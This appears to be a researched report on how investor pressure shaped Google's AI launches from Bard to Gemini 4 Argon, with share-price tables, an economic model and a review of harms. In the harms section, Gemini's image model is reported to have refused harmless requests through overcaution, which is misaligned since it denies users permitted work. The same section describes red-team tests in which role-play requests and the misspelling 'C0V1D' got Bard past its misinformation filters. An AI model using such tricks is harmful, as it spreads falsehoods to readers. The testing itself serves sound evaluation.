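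The analysts who then asked about AI did not press Pichai to hurry. Nowak asked how much the extra computing would reduce profit margins. Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how Google would weigh the opportunity against the danger of disrupting its own products. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked how it could bring AI products to market "without kind of sacrificing quality or trust along the way". Pichai told Anmuth that "the market is ready" and that Google would be careful, releasing some products as tests and scaling them up slowly. But he added that Google needed to be "iterating in public", meaning that users would help find faults.

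The call is therefore poor evidence that analysts demanded a launch, but it could still have made a delay harder. A Google employee who wanted three more months of testing already had to persuade managers that the testing was worth the time, and after 2 February was also asking Pichai to break a promise to investors.

### TCI's letter and the layoffs

An activist investor buys shares in a company and campaigns to change how executives run it. TCI Fund Management, a London hedge fund, had owned Alphabet shares since 2017. On 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, TCI's managing director, Christopher Hohn, wrote an open letter to Pichai. TCI's stake was worth more than $6 billion, according to Fox Business' *Activist investor TCI calls on Google parent Alphabet to slash costs*, or about half a percent of the company.

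Hohn complained about Alphabet's costs. Its expenses had risen 18% over the previous year and its revenue only 6%, PYMNTS reported. He wanted fewer employees, lower pay, larger share buybacks and a public target for profit margins, according to Bloomberg. He also asked Alphabet to at least halve funding for "Other Bets", its collection of long-shot businesses, Data Center Dynamics reported. He singled out Waymo, which makes self-driving cars. Alphabet's shares rose 4% that day, according to Reuters' *Hedge Fund TCI urges Alphabet to cut costs*, though one day's rise is weak evidence that other shareholders agreed with him.

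None of the demands in these reports concerned chatbots, and some could have slowed Google's AI work. Hohn wanted to halve funding for Other Bets, the unit under which Alphabet's accounts then listed its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Alphabet moved DeepMind out of the unit from the start of 2023. Ruth Porat, the chief financial officer, said this was because DeepMind was doing more work for the rest of the company.

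On 20 January 2023, Pichai announced that Alphabet would cut about 12,000 jobs, 6% of its staff. In his email, published as *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, he wrote that Google had "hired for a different economic reality" and did not mention investors. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2023) noted that the cuts followed pressure from investors, including TCI. Two weeks later, Porat told analysts that expenses could not grow faster than revenue, which was close to Hohn's argument.

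But Alphabet had its own reasons to cut jobs. Its quarterly profit had fallen 27% by October, and it had said then, before Hohn's letter, that it would cut hiring by more than half. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta were also laying people off. Hohn wanted deeper cuts than Alphabet made. On the day of the announcement he called them "a step in the right direction" and asked for a reduction of about 20%, to 150,000 employees (Taylor, 2023, *Rishi Sunak’s old hedge fund boss*). He also urged Alphabet to limit pay in shares "given the depressed share price". Alphabet's results were already a reason for cuts, and TCI probably strengthened the case.

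The layoffs matter to Bard's launch mainly because Pichai presented them as a way to pay for AI. "Being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others," he wrote, and he promised "entirely new experiences" for users. Carpenter (2023), in *Alphabet’s layoff notice shows Microsoft and OpenAI are getting under the Google parent’s skin*, read this as a message to employees and investors that Pichai had noticed Microsoft. When a chief executive cuts jobs and says the money should go to AI, investors will want to see AI products, and a model that only Google's employees can use does little to satisfy them.

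### Stein's model of short-termism

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who care about the share price can sacrifice the company's future even when investors are perfectly rational, if investors cannot see everything managers do. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that caring about the share price does shareholders no harm, because the price reflects what the company is worth and the way to raise it is to run the company well. He thought managers sacrifice the future when they own too little stock or misunderstand what moves its price.

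In Stein's model, a company's earnings are partly lasting and partly due to luck. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast earnings in later years. Managers can secretly raise this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Investors know this, so they correctly estimate how much managers have added and subtract it.

The managers keep padding earnings anyway. If one stopped, that manager's company would report lower earnings, investors would still subtract the usual amount, and the shares would fall below their true value. All the companies would be better off if none did it, but none can gain by stopping alone. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

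How much the managers sacrifice depends on three numbers. Call w the weight that a manager puts on today's share price, a the weight that investors put on current earnings when they forecast future ones, and r the yearly return that investors require. The manager goes on padding until one more dollar this year costs the company next year:

(1 + r) / (1 − w) × (1 + w × a / r) dollars

If r is 10%, a manager who ignores the share price (w = 0) stops when an extra dollar of earnings now costs $1.10 later, which is best for the company. With w at only 0.1 and a at 0.5, the manager continues until the last dollar costs $1.83. A small weight has a large effect because investors take an extra dollar of earnings as a sign of higher earnings in every later year.

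In the model, the temptation is greater at mature companies like Google than at startups, because investors can learn little about a startup's future from its current earnings. Managers also cut what investors cannot see, and safety testing is among the hardest investments to see. A new data centre appears in the accounts, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it spent two months or eight on testing a chatbot.

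The model does not fit Bard exactly, because the launch raised Google's costs and brought in no immediate earnings. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) describes a closer fit. In its model, a manager can work on sales growth or on profit margins, and one who cares about the current share price favours growth when investors are paying more attention to it. Hohn was focused on margins in November 2022, but by February 2023 many investors were paying attention to chatbots.

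### An invented example

Suppose a company has a chatbot that needs another year of testing. The company is worth 100 if it waits and 97 if it launches now, because the faults will drive some users away. Investors can judge a launched product, so they would value the company correctly at 97 after a launch. They cannot see an unreleased product. They believe that half of the companies that have not launched have a good chatbot and are worth 100, while the other half have nothing and are worth 80, so they value any such company at 90.

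The manager puts weight w on today's price and the rest, 1 − w, on the company's true value:

- Launching gives 97, whatever w is.
- Waiting gives 90w + 100(1 − w), which is 100 − 10w.

Launching is better for the manager when 97 is more than 100 − 10w, which happens when w is above 0.3. A manager with a weight of 0.2 waits, because waiting scores 98 and launching scores 97. At a weight of 0.4, waiting scores only 96, so the manager launches, and shareholders who meant to keep their shares lose 3.

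The threshold depends on what investors infer when a company doesn't launch a chatbot. If they come to expect every company with a good chatbot to launch it, they will conclude that a company that hasn't launched doesn't have one, and value it at 80. Waiting then gives 100 − 20w, and the threshold drops to 0.15. The manager with a weight of 0.2 now launches, as investors expected. ChatGPT may well have caused a change like this, since before November 2022 it was normal for a technology company not to have a public chatbot.

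Disclosure can reduce the pressure to launch early. If the company can show investors enough of its chatbot to raise the silent price to 98, waiting gives at least 98 and no manager launches early. But the evidence has to be hard to fake. Investors would have learned more about how LaMDA would cope with strangers from an independent testers' report than from Pichai's recorded conversations with Pluto and a paper airplane, which revealed little about this.

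Now suppose that an early launch also carries a 10% chance of a failure that would cost the company 40. This lowers the expected value of launching by 4, to 93. If investors see the risk, the share price on launch day is also 93, and the manager launches only when w is above 0.7. If they overlook it, the price is still 97, so launching is worth 93 + 4w to the manager, who launches when w is above 0.5.

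| Situation | Manager launches early if w is above |
|---|---|
| Investors value a silent company at 90 | 0.3 |
| Investors take silence to mean that there is no chatbot (80) | 0.15 |
| The company proves that it has a good chatbot (98) | never |
| 10% risk of a failure costing 40, which investors foresee | 0.7 |
| The same risk, which investors overlook | 0.5 |
| The same failure, but users bear the whole cost | 0.3 |

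The last row matters most for AI safety. A failure that hurts only users doesn't affect the manager's decision. Even a manager who ignored the share price would launch a harmful product if the company gained from it in the long run. Freeing managers from stock-market pressure would help only with harms that eventually hurt the company too.

### How common is short-termism?

The best-known evidence comes from *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004), which reports a late-2003 survey of 401 financial executives and interviews with another 20. It found that 78% would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. Executives said that the market reacts severely when a company misses its earnings target. They preferred to change what the company did rather than adjust its accounts, which surprised the researchers, according to *Three of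 Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same researchers, concluded that companies destroy more value in this way than investors had lost in the big frauds of the time.

The 78% is fairly convincing evidence that the practice is common, because people rarely invent unflattering things about themselves. It is less informative about how much value executives would give up, because it doesn't distinguish those who would give up a little from those who would give up a lot.

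Studies comparing listed and private companies have reached conflicting results about investment. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) found that listed American companies invest less than similar private ones and respond less to new opportunities. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, which is roughly what Stein's model predicts. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021), using American tax returns, found that listed companies invest more, especially in research. Companies choose whether to list, and those that do differ from the rest in many ways, so it's hard to know how much of either result is due to the stock market.

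Some economists doubt that the problem is large. Jensen pointed out that investors pay high prices for startups that lose money for years. He also cited a 1985 study by John McConnell and Chris Muscarella, in which share prices generally rose when companies announced more investment. Stein replied that prices would also rise on these announcements if managers were too short-sighted. Such managers would approve only exceptionally good projects, so any project they announced would be good news, and investors would never hear about the worthwhile ones they rejected. Steven Kaplan's (2018) argument is harder to answer. He noted that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for decades. If they had been right, corporate profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high.

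Nearly all of this research is about companies that invest too little. Releasing a product too soon is a different mistake, so the findings apply to it only if managers make both mistakes for the same reason. Kaplan's argument applies least well, because harm to users does not necessarily reduce profits.

### Founders' control and the board

One objection to applying this to Google is that outside investors could not remove its management. Alphabet has dual-class shares, meaning that some carry more votes than others. Class A shares have one vote each, Class B shares have ten, and Class C shares have none. In April 2023, Google's founders held most of the Class B shares, which gave Larry Page 26.3% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.0%. Together they owned less than 12% of the stock, according to a shareholder proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2023).

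The founders' votes decided the outcome when other shareholders objected. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 3.94 billion votes for a proposal to give every share an equal vote and 8.87 billion against. Page and Brin had about 7.58 billion votes between them. If they voted as the board recommended, about 75% of the other votes supported the proposal and about 60% opposed the executives' pay, which passed in an advisory vote.

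This removes some of the usual ways a share price puts pressure on managers. Stein suggested that managers might care about today's price because a low one invites a takeover, or because their company will soon need to sell new shares. Nobody could take over Alphabet without the founders' consent, and with $114 billion in hand it had no need to raise money. An activist like Hohn would normally threaten to replace directors if management ignored him, but at Alphabet he could only try to persuade them.

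The share price can still put pressure on Pichai through his pay, because the board chose to tie his income to it. Google could also lose staff whose shares have fallen in value, and analysts could embarrass Pichai if he missed a date he had given them.

The share price also matters more to the board than the founders' control suggests. In 2022 most outside directors received $350,000 in shares and $75,000 in cash, and Alphabet requires them to own at least $1 million of its stock. Page and Brin, who both sit on the board, had far more at stake. On 8 February 2023 the value of their Class B shares fell by about $6.3 billion. A paper loss of that size need not have made them impatient. They had kept their shares for more than two decades and had good reason to think about the long run, so their w in Stein's model was probably low.

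Pichai, by contrast, held less than 1% of the votes. Dual-class shares protected him from outside investors but not from Page and Brin, who could replace him whenever they agreed to. Both had stepped back from running the company, so they had to judge his work partly from a distance, and the share price is one of the easiest measures to follow that way. Pichai could safely disappoint investors over a chatbot only as long as the founders were willing to wait.

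## How did investors react to Google's later AI launches and failures?

Investors responded much better to Google's next big AI presentation than to the one in Paris. At its I/O developer conference on 10 May 2023, the company opened Bard to people in 180 countries without a waiting list and previewed AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Alphabet's shares rose 8.6% in two days, to $116.57, while the S&P 500 barely moved. That left the shares about 8% above their price before the Bard demo.

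The table compares Alphabet's price change with the S&P 500's at that conference and at the main events since. The gap is Alphabet's change minus the index's, in percentage points. It is rougher than the abnormal return because it assumes that Alphabet normally moves one for one with the market. The figures for the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, come from Taboga (2026), *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

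| Date | Event | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Gap | Is the cause clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 May 2023 | I/O conference | +8.6% | +0.3% | +8.3 | Yes |
| 6–7 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini | +4.5% | +0.4% | +4.1 | Fairly |
| 26 February 2024 | Criticism after Google suspends its image generator | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.0 | Fairly |
| 14–15 May 2024 | Google opens AI Overviews to American users | +2.0% | +1.7% | +0.3 | No visible reaction |
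| 23–24 May 2024 | Wrong answers from AI Overviews spread online | −0.8% | 0.0% | −0.8 | No visible reaction |
| 27 January 2025 | Delayed reaction to DeepSeek R1 | −4.2% | −1.5% | −2.7 | No: earnings season |
| 7 May 2025 | Testimony on falling searches in Apple's browser | −7.3% | +0.4% | −7.7 | Fairly |
| 18–19 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | +2.7% | −0.5% | +3.2 | Partly: a famous investor had just bought shares |
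| 16–17 July 2026 | Reports of a Gemini delay; release of Kimi K3 | −6.5% | −1.5% | −5.0 | No: both on one day, plus war news and a fall in chip shares |
| 1 October 2026 | Day after Google presents Gemini 4 Argon | slightly down | | | No |
| 29 October 2026 | Quarterly results | −12.6% | −0.3% | −12.3 | Yes, but not a launch or a failure |
| 30 November 2026 | Rebound in AI shares | about +7% | +0.7% | about +6 | No |

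A gap of a point or two is normal for Alphabet on a day without news, so neither of the May 2024 rows shows a reaction. The table probably exaggerates how strongly investors respond to AI news, because people tend to remember the events that moved the shares.

### Launches

Investors generally welcomed Google's launches until 2026. Google's shares slipped when it announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, then rose 5.3% the next day. It soon emerged that Google had edited its most impressive demonstration video, which seemed to show a spoken conversation about live footage. The model had worked from still images and written prompts. The shares fell 1.4% on 8 December.

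The Gemini video misled people about what the product could do, which seems worse than the telescope error, a single wrong sentence about astronomy. Yet Google's shares kept most of their gain. The most likely explanation is that investors thought Gemini was a strong model and cared more about that than about the video. This fits the view that they sold in February 2023 because Google looked weak next to Microsoft.

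Investors' response to Gemini 3 in November 2025 built up over several days. Alphabet's shares rose about another 6% on 24 November, after people had tried the model. Some of the enthusiasm came from the news on 14 November that Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, had a new stake in Alphabet.

Google presented Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 as its most advanced model, but this launch did not lift the shares, according to the German market report *Aktie konsolidiert* (2026). *Alphabet Slips After Gemini 4 Argon Launch as Tech Sector Rises* (Moadel, 2026) noted that investors sold Alphabet the next day while buying other technology shares. By late 2026 investors probably already expected Google to keep releasing better models. If so, managers gain nothing from launching on schedule but may still suffer if they miss a launch.

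### Errors

Investors punished a failure most clearly in February 2024. On 22 February, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from making pictures of people after it had drawn historically inaccurate ones. Alphabet's shares rose about 1% that day in a strong market. After a weekend of criticism, they fell 4.4% on Monday 26 February, cutting the company's market value by roughly $80 billion.

Investors may have feared that users would trust Google less, or concluded that its managers could not control their products. Either way, the worry didn't last. Although Google had not yet restored the image feature, the shares rose 4.6% on 18 March, to above their price before the fall, on news that Apple was negotiating to put Gemini in the iPhone.

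The shares fell less than 1% after AI Overviews gave wrong answers, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that investors punish errors. The answers appeared in Google's search engine, where far more people could see them than had seen the telescope advertisement. If the price reaction depended on how many users an error reached, this error should have caused the largest fall.

This time, nobody had a better search engine ready for disappointed users, whereas Microsoft seemed to in February 2023. Investors had also had 18 months to get used to chatbots that make things up. The three cases suggest that an error hurts the shares when it makes investors doubt that Google can compete, and otherwise has little effect, though three cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

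### Delay and the threat from rivals

Alphabet's largest share-price fall over competition followed testimony from an Apple executive rather than a mistake by Google. On 7 May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior vice-president at Apple, testified in the American government's antitrust case against Google that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, which he blamed on AI chatbots. Alphabet lost more than $140 billion of market value that day. Google replied within hours that its total number of searches was still growing, including those from Apple devices. Chatbots may not account for the whole loss, because the testimony was also relevant to Google's payments to be Safari's default search engine, which the court could have banned.

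The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 offers further, though less direct, evidence. Share prices moved mainly a week later, once data on R1's use had spread. Taboga argues that investors saw R1 as news about how cheaply a company could train and run a good model, and therefore about future demand for chips. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17%. Alphabet's fell 4.2%, which may have reflected doubts about its spending on data centres as much as fear for Google's chatbot.

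Alphabet's shares closed 4.4% lower at $354.64 on 16 July 2026. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) attributed the fall to reports that Google had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model by several months. The model had reportedly fallen short of Google's expectations, especially at writing software. In further bad news for Google that day, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Taboga lists the earnings season, a fall in chip shares and the war between the United States and Iran as other influences on prices around that time, but doesn't mention the Gemini delay.

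A rough way to separate the delay from Kimi K3 is to look at other large American technology companies, which faced the same new rival but had not postponed Gemini. Taboga gives these price changes:

| Company | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Average of the three | 0.0% | −2.9% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |

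Investors may well have disliked the delay, but these figures can't show how much of Alphabet's fall in July 2026 it caused. Alphabet did 3.6 points worse than the average of the other three that month, but it had done 4.2 points worse in January 2025, when there was no delay. It may simply be more exposed to new AI rivals than the others are.

Shares in Chinese laboratories that sell little besides AI models fell far more in July, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%. Taboga attributes this to customers buying a whole service, which makes companies with their own software, data centres and established users harder to replace. This should reassure a company like Google that a rival's launch does not threaten its survival and that it can be somewhat patient, even though its shares fell each time.

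### Do investors ever reward care?

The table shows no case of investors rewarding Google for caution. In July 2026 a Google spokesperson said the company was testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners and the American government, which resembles a careful release from the outside, and investors sold shares. But the reported reason for the delay was weak performance rather than danger, so investors were not choosing between safety and speed. Suspending the image generator was also cautious, but investors learned of it along with the failure that had made it necessary.

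Price reactions are also a poor way to detect rewards for care, because an event study needs a dated piece of news. If a company tests a chatbot for three more months and prevents a scandal, it avoids a fall in its share price, but there is no news for a study to examine. The benefits of a launch are much easier to measure because it has a date, a presentation and press coverage. Executives who watch the share price day by day also see more evidence of the benefits of launching than of the benefits of care.

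### Research on many releases

Studying many releases together can average out some of the chance price movements of a single day. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They first measured how closely each listed company's shares followed growth in AI use, using records of 380 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. They then compared the 20% of companies whose shares followed that growth most closely with the 20% whose shares followed it least.

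From the release date to five trading days later, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After the researchers adjusted for other known influences on share returns, such as company size, the difference was 0.9%. That adjusted result is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a difference that large fairly often. The difference began to open before the releases, perhaps because news leaked or developers launch when markets are already optimistic. The reaction to 36 releases by less prominent developers was weaker.

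The study measures how a model's release affects companies that are sensitive to AI in general, many of them outside the technology industry. Retailers had the most positive exposure of any industry, while the average for high technology was close to zero. The result shows that investors as a group treat major releases as good news for some companies at the expense of others, but the study does not measure whether launching a model raises the developer's own share price.

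Bond prices also suggest that investors care who will profit from a model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied 47 releases. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around the release of open ones, which anyone could download. The technology was similar in both cases. Shares of American technology companies may have done worse around the open releases, but those results were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

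### What companies tell investors about AI harms

Investors can react only to risks they know about. Companies listed in the United States must describe their important, or "material", risks in regular filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it when deciding whether to buy or sell. Companies must therefore disclose a risk of harm to other people only if it could also cost the company money.

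In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested which AI harms appear in company filings. They collected 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had caused harm since 2016, along with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For the 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed both before and after, they checked whether the filings mentioned the same type of risk, from a list of 24. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels closely matched a human checker's on a sample.

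Half of the 1,901 incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The kind of harm made an enormous difference:

- For failures of the system itself, such as false answers, crashes and security holes, the filings mentioned the type of risk in 67% of cases.
- For harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news and concentration of power, they did so in 2%.

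Alphabet's filings had warned in advance of the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures, but in none of its harms to society. The figures were 60% and none for Microsoft, and 61% and 4% for Meta. In November 2024, for example, Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings had already mentioned. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no filing mentioned that type of risk before or after.

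Risk disclosure has improved in some ways since ChatGPT's release. The share of incidents whose type of risk went unmentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for harms to society it has been 96% since 2024. The warnings also remain general. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to add wording about the specific product, technology or harm, so an investor who reads that a chatbot "may" give harmful answers will rarely learn from the filing that it already has.

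The study probably overstates how much the filings reveal, since it counts any mention of the right type of risk, however vague. But investors could have read about most of these events in the news even if the filings didn't mention them, because the incident databases rely on press coverage. The filings are better evidence of what companies expect to cost them money than of what investors knew. Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether the unmentioned harms cost the companies nothing or whether the companies left out a cost they should have disclosed. They think the first is more likely, because harms that identifiable people can sue over appear much more often in the filings.

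If they are right, a fuller filing would not make a share price respond to harm that costs the company nothing. They suggest that public authorities fine companies for such harms, which would turn the harms into a financial risk. They also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. Perhaps investors had already allowed for the risk, in which case disclosure spreads the fall in share price over time. The smaller reaction also gives managers a selfish reason to disclose risks.

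### Alphabet's market value in December 2026

Alphabet became far more valuable after the Bard demo. It was worth about $1.4 trillion on 7 February 2023, and passed $2 trillion in April 2024 and $3 trillion in September 2025. Its shares stood at about $371 just before the news of the Gemini delay in July 2026. If it still had the roughly 12.1 billion shares it had in late 2025, it would have been worth about $4.5 trillion.

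Alphabet's Class A shares fell 12.6% on 29 October 2026, their largest one-day loss in more than 20 years of trading, according to the Associated Press's *Alphabet's stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Alphabet had reported slower growth than analysts expected and had spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in a single quarter. Investors doubted that its AI spending would pay off. Assuming the number of shares had not changed, the loss was roughly $500 billion, about five times the loss on the day of the Bard demo.

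Alphabet's shares recovered to around $300 in November, then dropped again to a low of $238.05, 36% below their mid-July price. *Alphabet Is Most Beat Down AI Company* (McIntyre, 2026) listed three worries: an uncertain deal with Apple, a rival chatbot gaining ground, and the cost of data centres. On 30 November the shares jumped about 7%. The German report *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) attributed the rise to Google's progress in the AI race, but Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) described a recovery across AI companies, with Anthropic's shares up 11%.

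By 1 December Alphabet's stock had risen about 15% from its low, according to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026). That implies a price near $274 and a market value of about $3.3 trillion. *Alphabet Aktie* (2026) reported that the Class C shares fell 2.7% the next day. The S&P 500 lost 1.4% on 4 December in a sell-off led by technology companies.

Even so, the shares were worth about two and a half times what they had been before the Bard demo, while the S&P 500 had risen about 75%. This gain doesn't prove that Google was right to launch Bard when it did, because Alphabet also earned far more from search advertising and cloud computing in those years, and nobody knows what the shares would have been worth if Google had waited six months. By late 2026 investors were also worrying about how much Google was spending to keep pace, a concern that had hardly come up in February 2023.

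## Did the faster launches do harm, and did Google's caution return?

Alphabet's share price shows roughly what a launch did for its owners, but almost nothing about harm to anyone else. Google's faster launches could have hurt other people by producing wrong or offensive answers, making its search results less trustworthy, or pushing other AI companies to cut their own safety work. Researchers have measured the wrong answers fairly well. They know much less about trust in search, and the evidence on whether Google pushed other companies to cut safety work is mostly circumstantial.

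### How easily did Bard produce falsehoods?

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Bard soon after it opened to the public. Its analysts took 100 false stories already circulating online and asked Bard to write about each, often in the voice of a known spreader of misinformation or for the readers of a conspiracy website. Bard wrote misleading texts about 76 of the stories and debunked the other 24, according to a Bloomberg report republished by The Star as *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023). One 13-paragraph text claimed that global elites were plotting to reduce the population and that Covid-19 vaccines contain microchips.

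ChatGPT did worse on the same stories. It wrote misleading texts for 80 of them in January, when it ran on GPT-3.5, and for all 100 in March, when it ran on the newer GPT-4. Chance could easily explain the small gap between Bard and the older ChatGPT, but not the gap between Bard and GPT-4. NewsGuard said GPT-4 did worse because it had become better at explaining things, including false claims.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a separate test in April, published as *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat*. Its researchers listed 100 false and harmful claims on nine themes and spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying different requests. Bard produced the falsehood in 96 cases, 78 of them without any disclaimer. Those 78 included all ten claims about climate change but only five of the ten about vaccines. Bard usually refused or disagreed when the researchers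 asked simple questions, but it produced falsehoods when they asked it to play a character. Spelling Covid-19 as "C0V1D" also helped to get around its filters.

Both tests measured how easily testers could misuse Bard, not how often it misled people who asked honest questions. Allowing fifteen minutes of attempts also raised the failure rate, since one successful attempt was enough to count as a failure for Bard. People could already get such texts from ChatGPT, so Bard probably added little to the supply of propaganda. Still, Ghahramani had described this kind of misuse weeks before ChatGPT's release, when he explained why Google should not lead the way.

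Neither test covered what users did with Bard's answers. Google relied on users to be careful. In July 2023 Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google in Britain, advised people to check Bard's answers with ordinary search. Fortune (2023) pointed out that Bard's homepage mentioned "limitations" but did not include this advice.

NewsGuard has kept testing, with mixed results for Google. The table gives the share of responses that contained a false claim:

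| When | Task | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | Write about 100 false stories | 76% (Bard) | 80% (GPT-3.5), 100% (GPT-4) |
| August 2023 | Write about a random sample of 100 false stories | 80% (Bard) | 98% (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | Answer a mix of honest questions and malicious requests | 17% (Gemini) | 40% (ChatGPT) |
| February 2026 | Speak false claims in the style of a radio report | 50% (Gemini Live) | 45% (ChatGPT Voice) |

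*Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard Still Spread Misinformation* (Brewster and Sadeghi, 2023) concluded after the second round that the companies had made no progress in six months. The 2025 figures that Euronews (2025) reported look far better, partly because that test was easier. In the voice test in *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), Amazon's Alexa+ declined to repeat any of the falsehoods. So a company can block most requests of this kind if it wants to, and three years after Bard's launch Google still had not done so in its voice product.

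### The image generator of February 2024

An image model learns from pictures on the web and repeats their patterns, including stereotypes. Wired reported in 2025 that employees who reviewed Gemini's image generator before its release had worried about racist pictures and wanted Google to stop it from drawing people. Google released it at the start of February 2024 with the ability to draw people.

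Gemini caused a scandal when users asked for German soldiers of 1943 and it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which made sense for requests that left ethnicity open, such as "someone walking a dog", but the tuning also affected requests where the historical setting determined ethnicity. Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

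Raghavan did not describe how the tuning worked. In one common method, the chatbot rewrites a request before it reaches the image model, adding words that ask for people of different backgrounds. If the rewriting step ignores dates and places, it will add the same words to "football players" and to "German soldiers in 1943".

The failure therefore came from Google's own correction for the danger reviewers had feared. The reviewers predicted the wrong failure, but their proposed remedy would have prevented the one that occurred. Google had included a safeguard but had not checked it properly. A few requests for historical figures would have exposed the fault in an afternoon.

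Google's response was slower and more careful than the launch. After it suspended pictures of people on 22 February, Pichai told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable" and promised better launch procedures and more testing. Google did not allow pictures of people again until late August, at first only for paying users. The suspension lasted half a year, longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and Bard's, so Google was evidently able to wait once everyone had seen the fault.

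### AI Overviews and the advice to eat rocks

In May 2024, Google opened AI Overviews, its AI-written answers, to all American users. The system first finds pages with Google's ordinary search technology, and a language model then summarizes the best results instead of answering from its training alone, as some chatbots do. Google chose this design to prevent the model from inventing an answer when it is unsure, the error Dean had warned staff about in December 2022.

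The errors came instead from the pages the overviews drew on. Hardly anyone had ever asked Google how many rocks to eat, and almost nobody had written about it seriously. *AI Overviews*, Google's explanation at the end of that month, calls such a gap in serious writing a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the overview repeated it. Another overview took a forum user's advice to keep cheese on a pizza with glue.

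Google made more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. It limited the use of satire and forum posts, improved the detection of nonsensical questions, and stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query. It also complained that many of the worst screenshots of overviews were fake, which was partly justified.

Two claims in Google's defence of its overviews do not show how often the answers were wrong. The company found a violation of its content policies in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview, but those policies cover harmful and obscene material, so an answer can be wrong without violating them. Google also said that overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts it had long shown above search results, but it did not say how accurate the snippets were.

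Google's better argument was that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". It had tested overviews on typical queries, had people try to break them, and offered an earlier version to volunteers for a year, yet no one had caught the rock question. Pichai had made the same case to analysts in February 2023, when he spoke of "iterating in public". Public use does quickly reveal faults that a company's testers miss.

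However, it finds some faults much better than others. Millions of people will share a screenshot about eating rocks because it is funny. A slightly wrong answer about a drug dose looks like any other answer, and the person who acts on it may never learn that it was wrong. Jokes and satire are also so common on the web that testers could have looked for them before the launch.

### Do people trust search less?

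In his February 2024 apology, Raghavan recommended relying on Google Search rather than Gemini for current events, because Search got its information from separate systems. Less than three months later, Google was placing AI-written text at the top of Search results.

Google had said that its AI overviews show only information that top web results back up. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis later found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabrications. Google replied that an overview sometimes combines information from several pages.

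NPR and NewsGuard also compared AI answers with ordinary search results in July 2026. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed the story was true. The chatbots corrected the story about three-quarters of the time. The links on the first page of search results failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above the links failed more often still. Google's summaries did better than Microsoft's and corrected the story in most cases.

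Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Even so, the comparison reflects badly on how Google introduced AI into search. The chatbot, which people choose to open, did well in the test, while the summaries, which appear automatically, did worse as a group. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and its users cannot turn them off.

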